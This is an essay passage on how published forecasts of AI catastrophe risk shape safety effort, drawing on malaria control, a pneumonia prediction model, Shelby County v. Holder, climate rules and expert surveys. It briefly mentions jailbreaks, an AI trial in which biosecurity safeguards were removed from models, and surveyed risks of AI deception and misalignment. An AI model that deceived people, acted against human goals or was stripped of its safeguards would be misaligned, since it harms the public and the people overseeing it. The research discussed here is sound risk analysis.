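
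It is easy to see why a forecaster might overstate the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5.26% if the forecaster publishes 5.26%, but falls to 1% if the forecaster publishes 10%. The accurate forecast then leaves catastrophe more than five times as likely as the exaggerated one. Someone willing to lie to save one life would find it hard to refuse to exaggerate a percentage when billions of lives are at stake.

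But this assumes that the forecaster knows how everyone will react, and that readers don't know what the forecaster is doing. If readers find out and start halving the forecaster's numbers, a published 10% produces only half the full effort, and the risk is 5.5%, slightly higher than if the forecaster had published an honest number and readers had believed it. If readers halve other forecasters' numbers too, an honest 5.26% leads to a risk of about 7.6%. *Save 2050* makes the related point that people soon stop trusting a forecasting platform if its predictions keep failing.

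Shading a forecast also takes the spending decision away from the government, which is supposed to make it. The model leaves out the cost of safety effort, and a government that knew the true figures might choose to spend less than the maximum, perhaps because the money would save more lives elsewhere. Forecasters who want AI to advance faster could use the same excuse to shade their numbers downward. If both sides do this, readers can learn only which side each forecaster is on.

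These objections seem strong enough to rule out shading in practice, especially since the forecaster can usually raise the same alarm honestly. In the model, the forecaster can truthfully say "10% if governments do nothing", even though 10% is false as a forecast of what will happen. *Save 2050* recommends this kind of wording, with several scenarios side by side. But it fails when people repeat the number without the condition, as they often do.

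The full schedule gives such a figure for every level of effort, which also solves the problem of the 3% threshold, where any single-number forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and that distancing always works. Then a forecast above 50% is followed by few infections, and a lower one by many. A forecaster can instead say "many infections without distancing, few with it", which is correct whatever the policymakers do. Climate scientists already publish projected temperatures for several paths of air pollution.

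Boeken and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated condition. This requirement is hard to meet for AI. If the schedule gives the risk for each level of government funding, and publishing it also makes developers more careful, then the risk at every level changes and the whole schedule is wrong. The forecaster can address this by including developers' own safeguards in the definition of effort, but a broad definition can become vague. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about AI risks with and without additional mitigation, and acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different packages of policies.

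A schedule doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, either. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. If the forecaster announces a terrible jam there, every driver takes Route B. The forecaster then scores well for predicting that and is never penalized for the false forecast about Route A. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out. Another is to estimate from repeated outcomes how far the forecast was from the true probabilities. But their formula for yes-or-no events needs at least two observations of each action, which would be impossible if the first ended in extinction.

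For a government deciding on a safety budget, the schedule is still the best of the four, because officials can see from it what their choice would change, and it leaves the choice to them. A forecaster who also wants to say what will probably happen can add a separate estimate of what governments will do. Publishing that estimate may change what governments do and so make it wrong, but the schedule will remain correct.

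### How strongly policy reacts

This matters only if published forecasts affect policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, asserts that they do but doesn't measure the effects. According to the review, optimistic forecasts about AGI attract money and talent and signal that regulation is urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Its main example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The example is good evidence that a forecast can coordinate companies that stand to lose by falling behind, but it is little evidence of how governments respond to a small probability of disaster.

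Elections are a better-studied case. Voters who see a poll may move towards the leading party or the one behind, but even here published studies disagree about how strong each tendency is, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that a forecast changes behaviour only once it is common knowledge and stays so long enough for people to organise around it. The effect of any one forecast is also hard to isolate, because donors and journalists respond to polls, debates and party data at the same time.

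The evidence about AI has the same difficulty. Evan Hubinger's forecast and Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence made news in the same week, but Jacob Coxon's resignation post was also spreading then, and there is no evidence that the forecast itself influenced any senator. The public and official response reassured some of the worried participants in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, but it followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so forecasts may have had little to do with it.

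One sceptic in that study relied on this feedback, giving a low forecast partly because safety researchers gave high ones. The reasoning is sound as long as the researchers stay worried. If they relaxed because of the sceptic's low forecast, one of the reasons for that forecast would be weaker.

The model suggests that a weak reaction would make little difference to a forecast's accuracy. Suppose governments would make the full effort only at a published risk of 90%, and react in proportion below that. If they are making no effort now, and a forecaster publishes 10% without allowing for their reaction, the risk will fall to 9%. That error is small compared with the other uncertainties in such an estimate. Most individual forecasts of AI catastrophe probably have less influence than that. A figure that a government adopted as its official estimate, and consulted every year when it set the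 safety budget, could have much more.

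## Cases where protection was judged unnecessary because harm was low

In the invented model of risk and effort, governments cut their effort when forecasters publish a low number. People can also relax without a forecast, because they see little harm. This is commonly called the *preparedness paradox*: when people prepare well for a disaster and it does little damage, others conclude that the danger was small and the preparation unnecessary. For example, engineers spent years fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, critics called the work an overreaction.

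The phrase dates from at least 1949, when the US general Omar Bradley used it to mean that a country can bankrupt itself by paying for an army that is always ready. It became popular in its present sense during the Covid-19 pandemic.

People who make this mistake treat the residual risk as if it were the no-mitigation risk. But low harm doesn't prove that the protection worked, either, because some preparations are a waste. To tell the difference, somebody has to find out what happens without the protection, as governments and donors have done dozens of times with malaria.

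### Malaria after control stopped

The main protection in most of these cases was spraying insecticide inside houses to kill the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) explain in *Malaria resurgence* that every area has an intrinsic potential for malaria, set by its ecology, its mosquitoes and how people live there. Spraying reduces malaria cases but usually leaves this potential unchanged, so cases climb back towards their old level if the spraying stops.

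Sri Lanka had 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946. After a spraying campaign, it had only 17 cases in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. The World Health Organization then advised countries to stop spraying wherever malaria seemed to have stopped spreading, and Sri Lanka did so in 1964. By 1969 it had 538,000 cases. Weaker monitoring and the movement of people for mining and farming made the return worse.

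The same review describes other places where people relaxed after a success:

| Place | What people saw | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1.7% of tested blood samples contained the parasite in 1969 | foreign donors phased out their support in 1970 | 8.0% of samples contained it within six years |
| Swaziland | malaria no longer seemed to be a public health problem in the 1950s | funders made large cuts, and the staff shrank from 36 to seven by the end of the 1960s | epidemics with thousands of cases |
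| Zanzibar | the share of people infected fell from 76% in 1957 to under 5% in 1967 | Sheik Karume suspended the spraying because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof" | 54% infected on the island of Unguja by 1973 |
| Mauritius | the country gained official certification that malaria was gone | officials stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control | malaria returned after a natural disaster |

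To find such cases, Cohen and colleagues searched medical databases for reports of malaria resurging. They counted a resurgence only if cases rose for more than one year or season, in a place where control had previously pushed them down. They screened 927 records and ended with 208 reports, which describe 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Two reviewers then sorted the causes that the reports suggested. Many resurgences had more than one:

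- weakened control programmes, in 68 of the 75 (91%);
- a rise in the area's potential for malaria, for example through migration or new irrigation, in 44 (59%);
- mosquitoes resistant to insecticide or parasites resistant to drugs, in 24 (32%).

The 91% includes resurgences in which programmes weakened because of war or, most often, a shortage of money (37 of the 68 cases according to the main text, 39 according to the abstract), so it isn't the share that complacency caused. In India, cases had fallen to about 100,000 by 1965. The US then stopped supplying insecticide, India couldn't buy or make enough, and by 1976 there were 6 million cases. This could have happened even if everyone in India still thought malaria was dangerous. Cohen and colleagues do say that in several countries donors seem to have moved their money elsewhere because malaria had fallen, but they don't count these cases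 separately. The reports cite complacency or poor execution in 32 cases, which may include programmes that were badly run without anyone being complacent.

The evidence on causes is also thin, a limitation acknowledged in the review. Of 273 suggested causes, only 45 (16%) came with any detailed analysis. Weakened control accounts for 27 of those 45, so the better evidence still supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. The lead author worked at the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which received funding to support malaria control programmes. But officials who run such programmes may be reluctant to blame their own failings in print.

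A bigger obstacle to drawing a general lesson is that the reviewers collected only resurgences, so they can't say how often a government cuts malaria control and malaria doesn't return. Other researchers had identified 50 programmes that eliminated malaria, and only four of those appear among the 75 resurgences. According to *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, a resurgence isn't inevitable if people have made substantial progress against the mosquitoes or have much better access to treatment, and keep those measures up. Economic development can also lower an area's potential for malaria until it no longer needs active control. A low case count is therefore sometimes a good reason to stop spraying, but only if the disease couldn't easily start spreading again.

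The most convincing cases come from places where protection stopped but little else had changed. In Garki, in northern Nigeria, a trial brought the share of people infected with malaria below 5%, and it went back to around 50% soon after the trial ended. In Uganda, malaria returned when a successful spraying programme stopped, and spraying worked again when health workers resumed it. Even for someone who doubts the 91% figure, these results are hard to explain unless spraying caused most of the reduction.

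### The pneumonia model that misread asthma

The same mistake can arise in a computer's predictions, without any complacency. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which would save money and spare those at home the dangers of a hospital stay.

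One of the systems learned from past patients' records the rule that people with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. This surprised the researchers, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthmatic patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

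As a hypothetical example of a hospital following the rule, suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% die when they stay at home. The hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%. The model was trained only on asthmatic patients who got intensive care, so it predicts a 5% risk for the next asthmatic patient, and the hospital sends that patient home, where the risk is 25%. The 5% prediction is accurate only for patients who get intensive care, so the hospital can't use it to decide who needs that care.

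Greater accuracy wouldn't have helped, because a system that predicts the records well will reproduce whatever pattern the treatment produced in them. The most accurate systems in the project were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived from one set of records, the networks assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. Forecasting tournaments also reward this kind of accuracy, and a forecaster with an excellent record of predicting the world under present policies may have no special skill at predicting it under different ones.

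The researchers decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried about similar errors they couldn't see. Perhaps pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma rule too, but a person could find and change its weight for asthma.

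So no asthmatic patient lost care because of the mistake. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues analysed records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom about 11% had died. They used a newer model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive treatment.

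The most reliable way to measure the untreated risk would be to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen asthmatic patients, which would usually be unethical. Statisticians have other ways to estimate it, but the researchers in this case spotted the error because they already knew something about asthma that the model didn't capture. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what happens when people stop working on AI safety.

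### *Shelby County* and the umbrella

The Supreme Court case *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) is the best-known legal dispute over this kind of reasoning. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide and added a stronger protection in places with a history of it, mostly in the South. Those places had to get federal approval, known as preclearance, before changing any voting rule, even the location of a polling station.

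A formula in the Act determined which places needed approval. It originally covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 presidential election. Congress later added places that met similar conditions in 1968 or 1972. In 2006 it renewed the system for another 25 years without updating the formula, and Shelby County in Alabama sued.

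By then the harm that the Act was meant to prevent looked much smaller. In Mississippi in 1965, 69.9% of white adults and 6.7% of Black adults were registered to vote. In 2004 the figures were 72.3% and 76.1%. Federal officials objected to 14.2% of proposed rule changes in the first decade of preclearance, but only 0.16% in the last decade before the 2006 renewal. Chief Justice John Roberts gave these numbers in the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He agreed that the Act deserved much of the credit for the improvement.

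In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court struck down the formula by five votes to four, which suspended preclearance. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that ending a protection that still worked was "like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". She argued that preclearance was itself one of the current conditions that the majority said the formula had to reflect.

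The umbrella comparison leaves out part of the majority's argument, which was about how Congress chose the states to cover. Roberts accepted that voting discrimination still existed, and he didn't rule on preclearance itself. He objected that Congress was treating states differently on the basis of 40-year-old facts, including literacy tests that had been illegal everywhere for decades. A lower court judge had found that the five worst places outside the formula had worse records than eight of the places inside it. Roberts said Congress could write a new formula if it used current evidence.

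Roberts also answered the umbrella argument. The Act's defenders said that places were behaving well because preclearance deterred them from doing otherwise. Roberts wrote that if a court accepted this, preclearance would be "effectively immune from scrutiny", because its defenders could say the same however good the record became. This seems to be a serious objection, and it applies to AI safety work too. If the head of a safety programme says that a year without disasters proves the programme works, and that a disaster would prove it needs more money, the funder has no way to find out if the programme is useless.

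Ginsburg described a trap facing laws against discrimination. If such a law works, little discrimination will be left to point to, and opponents will say that nobody needs the law. If plenty remains because the law doesn't work, they will say that it has failed.

Evidence other than the amount of harm can show whether a protection is still needed, such as how often it blocks attempts to cause harm. Ginsburg noted that federal officials blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006, and that most of their objections included a finding that the discrimination was intentional. They made more objections from 1982 to 2004 (626) than from 1965 to 1982 (490). Roberts's 0.16% objection rate is consistent with this because officials reviewed a very large number of proposals, most of them routine.

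*Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports that federal officials made only 76 objections from 2000 to 2012. That record is ambiguous, because local governments might have lost interest in discriminating, or they might have stopped proposing changes that they expected federal officials to reject. A 2012 study supports the second explanation. It found that local election officials around the country were less helpful to voters from some ethnic groups who wrote to them with questions, but it didn't find this in places under preclearance. When other researchers ran a similar study after the ruling, those places no longer differed from the rest of the country.

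### What happened to the rules and to turnout

Within a day of the ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that preclearance had blocked. North Carolina soon passed a long list of voting restrictions. After three years of litigation, a federal court struck them down for targeting Black voters with "almost surgical precision".

Komisarchik and White compared the states that preclearance had fully covered with the rest of the country, before and after the 2013 ruling. They estimated that the ruling made a state about 44 percentage points more likely to have a photo identification law. They found mixed evidence on how local officials ran elections, such as how many people they removed from the electoral register.

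It is much less clear that fewer people voted as a result. Komisarchik and White found little change in the gap between Black and white turnout, using data up to 2020. *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout* (Billings, Braun and colleagues, 2022) found that Black turnout fell by about 1 percentage point relative to white turnout, and by more in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations. That study covered only registered voters and elections up to 2018, so it would have missed anyone the new rules kept off the register.

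Two later studies disagree about whether the ruling harmed minority turnout. *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap* (Morris and Miller, 2025) used nearly a billion voting records from 2008 to 2022 and found that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew everywhere after 2012, but twice as fast in the counties that preclearance had covered. It estimates that hundreds of thousands of people didn't vote in 2022 because of policies that preclearance could have blocked. *Does Federal Preclearance Make a Difference?* (Cirillo and Milyo, 2026) used a large survey from 2008 to 2024, checked against official voting records, and found no evidence that the ruling harmed minority turnout or registration.

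These studies use different data and compare different groups, and it isn't obvious which is right. Small effects are hard to detect when turnout swings between elections for many other reasons. One possible explanation was that the ruling angered minority voters, and their higher turnout hid the damage. Cirillo and Milyo found no support for this, and Komisarchik and White found only limited signs of it.

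If the effect was small, that somewhat weakens the umbrella comparison, because the people who lost protection mostly weren't seriously harmed. But it wouldn't show that preclearance had never done much. Ang's *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* estimates that when Congress extended preclearance to new places in 1975, turnout there rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the long run. Removing a protection that did a lot of good can cause little immediate harm, because some of the gains last and other protections remain. Literacy tests and discriminatory voting rules in general stayed illegal after 2013. The newer restrictions are also much weaker than the old ones. In one study of elections in Michigan and Florida, at most 0.31% of voters had voted without identification, so a law requiring it would have directly affected few of them.

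Those remaining protections may now be weaker too. Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, argues that the Supreme Court has killed off the Voting Rights Act with a later ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*. The turnout studies measured the loss of preclearance while the rest of the Act was still in force, so they can't show what happens when the other protections are lost as well.

### Climate forecasts and the repeal of US emissions rules

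Climate is a messier case because projections of global warming have fallen for several reasons. Much of the argument is about RCP8.5, the worst of the four standard emissions paths that climate scientists adopted around 2010. It describes a world with no new climate policy, where people burn far more coal than today. Many studies presented it as business as usual, the path emissions would follow if governments did nothing more.

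Critics of RCP8.5 say it was never likely, because the world was never going to burn as much coal as it assumes. Researchers who defend it mostly treat it as a stress test, or say that warming could release more carbon from soils and forests than models assume. Both sides can agree that emissions are now well below it, partly because of climate policy and partly because of the falling price of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries.

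Ord distinguishes a risk that people have lowered from one that was lower all along, but cheap clean energy falls somewhere in between. In an invented example, a projection for 2100 falls from 4.5°C to 3°C. Correcting the assumptions about coal accounts for 0.9°C, cheaper clean energy for 0.3°C and current climate policies for 0.3°C. If governments repeal the policies, the last 0.3°C comes back. Most of the gain from clean energy probably stays, even if subsidies paid for some of the early progress, because manufacturers will still know how to make cheap solar panels. The coal correction stays whatever governments do. The whole fall is therefore not evidence that climate policy is unnecessary, since 0.3°C of it depends on policy, though crediting policy with all 1.5°C would overstate its effect fivefold.

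The Trump administration has used arguments against RCP8.5. In a May 2025 executive order on scientific standards, the president criticised federal agencies for relying on it, saying its assumptions about coal were highly unlikely. A report for the Department of Energy that July also called the extreme emissions scenarios implausible.

The most important emissions rules were already under attack by then. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally concluded that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and this "endangerment finding" was the basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. According to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, the agency published a proposal to reconsider the finding in August 2025, which also made it possible to revise its assessment of climate risks. The proposal received more than 570,000 comments. In February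 2026 the agency announced that it was withdrawing the finding and repealing all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

But the EPA changed its argument. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) reports that the final rule drops the proposal's science-based rationale. The agency now argues mainly that the Clean Air Act doesn't give it the power to regulate these emissions, and that emissions from new vehicles are too small to matter. The administration has cited the unlikelihood of RCP8.5 to criticize how agencies assess climate risk, but its case for the repeal doesn't formally depend on how much warming is expected.

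Critics say the EPA's argument still depends on scientific claims. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* calls the new reasoning a disguise, because many of the supposedly legal arguments still rely on disputing basic climate science. Kranz and colleagues likewise say that the claim about small emissions is a scientific conclusion. In April 2026, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations petitioned the EPA to reconsider. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they complained that the agency relied on technical analyses it carried out after the public comment period had closed.

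The argument that vehicle emissions are too small to matter rightly addresses what the repeal would change. But almost every source of greenhouse gases is small compared with the world total, so the argument would apply to nearly all of them. The argument that releasing one more AI model with few safeguards adds little risk has the same weakness.

RCP8.5 would have been a poor basis for the repeal anyway. If the worst path was always unlikely, emissions rules probably prevent less damage than people used to think, and a government could reasonably spend less on them. To show the rules aren't worth having, the government would need to compare warming with and without them on a likely path.

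### How AI differs from these cases

For malaria and voting, researchers can compare outcomes with and without the protection, even if they disagree about the comparison. The pneumonia researchers had records of how asthmatic patients did in intensive care but not at home, so they relied on medical knowledge to estimate how the same patients would do there. Climate scientists must use models to estimate warming in scenarios that didn't happen, but they can check those models against more than a century of measurements.

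No such evidence exists for AI, because no AI catastrophe has happened, with or without safety work. This may be because safety work is succeeding, because AI isn't very dangerous, or because nobody has yet built a system capable of causing a catastrophe. Roberts's objection is therefore harder to answer than it was in 2013, since supporters of AI safety work can't point to a bad period before the protection began, as Ginsburg could with the South before 1965.

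They can look for evidence like her 700 blocked changes. A developer can count the dangerous requests that its safeguards stop, or test the same model with and without a safeguard. OpenAI and Apollo Research made this kind of comparison when they tested deliberative alignment. Such evidence can show that a particular safeguard has an effect, and a funder should be suspicious of a programme that never produces any. But it comes from tests of existing models, and turning it into a probability of catastrophe requires many further assumptions.

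The malaria record also can't be used to estimate the odds that a cut to AI safety work would go badly, since it includes only cuts that did go badly, and AI systems, unlike mosquitoes, become more capable every few months. It does show how much a government gains from being able to reverse a decision. Madagascar let its malaria programme lapse, saw cases rise, started spraying again and brought the disease back under control. A government that cut AI safety work could do the same if the first consequences were small accidents that it noticed in time, but not if the first clear sign of the mistake was the catastrophe itself.

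## Studies that estimate AI risk with and without mitigation

Researchers have no AI catastrophe to study, so to compare the risk with and without mitigation, they have to ask people to estimate both. Two groups did this in 2025, one for epidemics and the other for a wide range of AI risks. In December 2026, forecasters modelled the effect of a single safety measure, a training delay at Anthropic.

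### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000, with or without the help of AI. They then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities, and once more on the assumption that certain safeguards were also in place. These are the experts' medians:

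| What the experts assumed | Risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on a test of practical biology | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| AI gives half of non-experts that skill, and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download and alter them, and guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all of these safeguards, so it doesn't show what a country would gain from the DNA checks alone.

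On these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk without the package of safeguards and 0.1 points with it. The 0.4% estimate depends on the safeguards being in place, so citing it as a reason to drop them would be self-defeating.

The 1.25% probably understates the risk without the package. The experts were told to assume an AI ability, and nothing in the question ruled safeguards out, so an expert who thought governments and developers might adopt them anyway would have allowed for that. Suppose one expert gave both median answers and thought the package had a 50% chance of being adopted. That expert must put the risk without it at 2.1%, because

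0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 2.1% = 1.25%

If the expert gave the package an 80% chance, the risk without it would be 4.65%. The institute's summary doesn't report how likely the experts thought the package was, so the published medians aren't enough to make this correction. The medians may also come from different people, since the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another.

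The baseline depended on AI progress as well as safeguards. Most of the experts thought AI would gain the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040. But the institute tested current models with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team of biologists by April 2025. AI had probably gained at least one of the other abilities too.

An expert who gave 0.3% as a baseline and 1.5% if AI passed the biology test by early 2026 can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of passing by then, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. To be consistent, that expert had to raise the baseline to 1.5% once AI passed, unless something else had changed. So an assumption behind a low forecast can fail even if no one cuts a safety budget, and anyone who quotes the 0.3% today is relying on an expectation about AI that turned out to be wrong.

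### What a laboratory trial changed

The institute soon had a chance to see how forecasters respond to new evidence about the technology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. It accompanied a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others also had several language models from the summer of 2025.

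The models didn't help. In the internet-only group, 6.6% of people completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their forecasts, 30 left them alone and nine raised them. (The outcome was slightly broader than in the earlier study, because it also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.)

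This fall is evidential in Ord's terms, not a result of mitigation, and it would remain if safeguards were cut. Active Site had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of the models, so refusals alone can't explain the novices' poor results. The fall is also modest, and it concerns models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median rose to 0.7%.

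The trial had no group that used the same models with every safeguard switched on, so it can't show how effective the safeguards are. Parry and colleagues also didn't ask forecasters to suppose that developers would strengthen or remove the safeguards.

Oddly, the starting figure was still 0.3%, even though AI had by then passed the test that led the earlier experts to say 1.5%. The forecasters may have thought the test less important than those experts did, or expected better safeguards. The two groups also had a different mix of people. It would be rash to assume that forecasters will adopt their conditional answer once the condition is met.

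The errors also went in both directions, since the earlier experts underestimated AI's progress on a test and the later forecasters overestimated what it could do in a laboratory. Neither result gives much reason to trust a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Business as usual and "pragmatic mitigations"

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covers many risks besides epidemics. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. This study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025 and was published in June 2026. The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For example, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous AI capabilities and 68 in competition between developers.

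For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to late 2030. Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks.

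A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable harm that is hard to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe from five of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI with abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm) | 21.5% | 12% |
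| Weapons and cyberattacks (people using AI to attack others) | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation (a few groups gaining most of the power and benefits) | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values) | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI) | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought pragmatic efforts would reduce the expected severity of all 24 risks. This isn't surprising, because someone who has just been asked to imagine cost-effective efforts against a risk is unlikely to say they would achieve nothing. The amount of risk the experts thought would remain is more informative. Even with the extra efforts, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave five of them more than 10%.

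The size of the reductions is harder to interpret. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a more specific version, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages as a result, perhaps a testing law in one case and an agreement between the US and China in another. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore an average over many unstated policies, and a legislator can't use it to estimate what any one bill would do.

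The scenario also assumes that a large part of the difficulty has been overcome. Competitive dynamics shows the largest proportional fall in the table, about 58%, but competition is one reason developers might not make the mitigation efforts. A developer that slows down to be careful puts only itself at a disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. The 7% is the experts' estimate for a world in which organisations and governments have solved this problem, and the study does not estimate how likely that world is.

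The largest reductions tended to be in the risks that started highest. This might mean that those risks are easier to reduce, that people are already working on them, or simply that higher estimates have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They also didn't ask how well particular safeguards work or what they cost.

These probabilities are far higher than the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, partly because the definition of catastrophe is much looser. The experts were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated the areas they knew best, so they may well be more worried than other experts.

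If the estimates are too high by the same factor in both scenarios, the proportional reduction would still be right, but the reduction in percentage points would be too large. Suppose the true risk from dangerous capabilities is a tenth of the estimate in each scenario. Pragmatic efforts would then lower it from 2.15% to 1.2%, which is still a 44% reduction, but only about 1 percentage point instead of 9.5. A budget decision depends on the reduction in percentage points, which is the less reliable of the two figures.

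### A training delay measured in days

Dario Amodei's forecast of AI risk is conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risks depend on the choices of developers and governments, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

One of those choices is to delay training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months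 apart. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the rest of the company's research continues. The estimate comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

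The group also modelled waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
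| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60–90-day estimate generous, because the wait would have to apply to every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their agreement with Lifland gives his figures limited support, since both rely on the same model of AI progress.

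All of these estimates are in units of time, and converting them to risk requires an assumption about what people would do with that time. Suppose, for illustration, that one more year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that each day helps equally. Three days would then lower it by about 0.04 percentage points. At the values Charles Jones uses, even this reduction would be worth about $4,000 per person if the catastrophe killed everyone, so a delay of 2 to 3 days isn't obviously trivial. But three days would be worth nothing if preparation helps only when it lasts for years.

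The estimate that a dangerous model will arrive 2 to 3 days later also leaves out any safety benefit from how Anthropic uses the six-week delay. If it makes its weights harder to steal during that time, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

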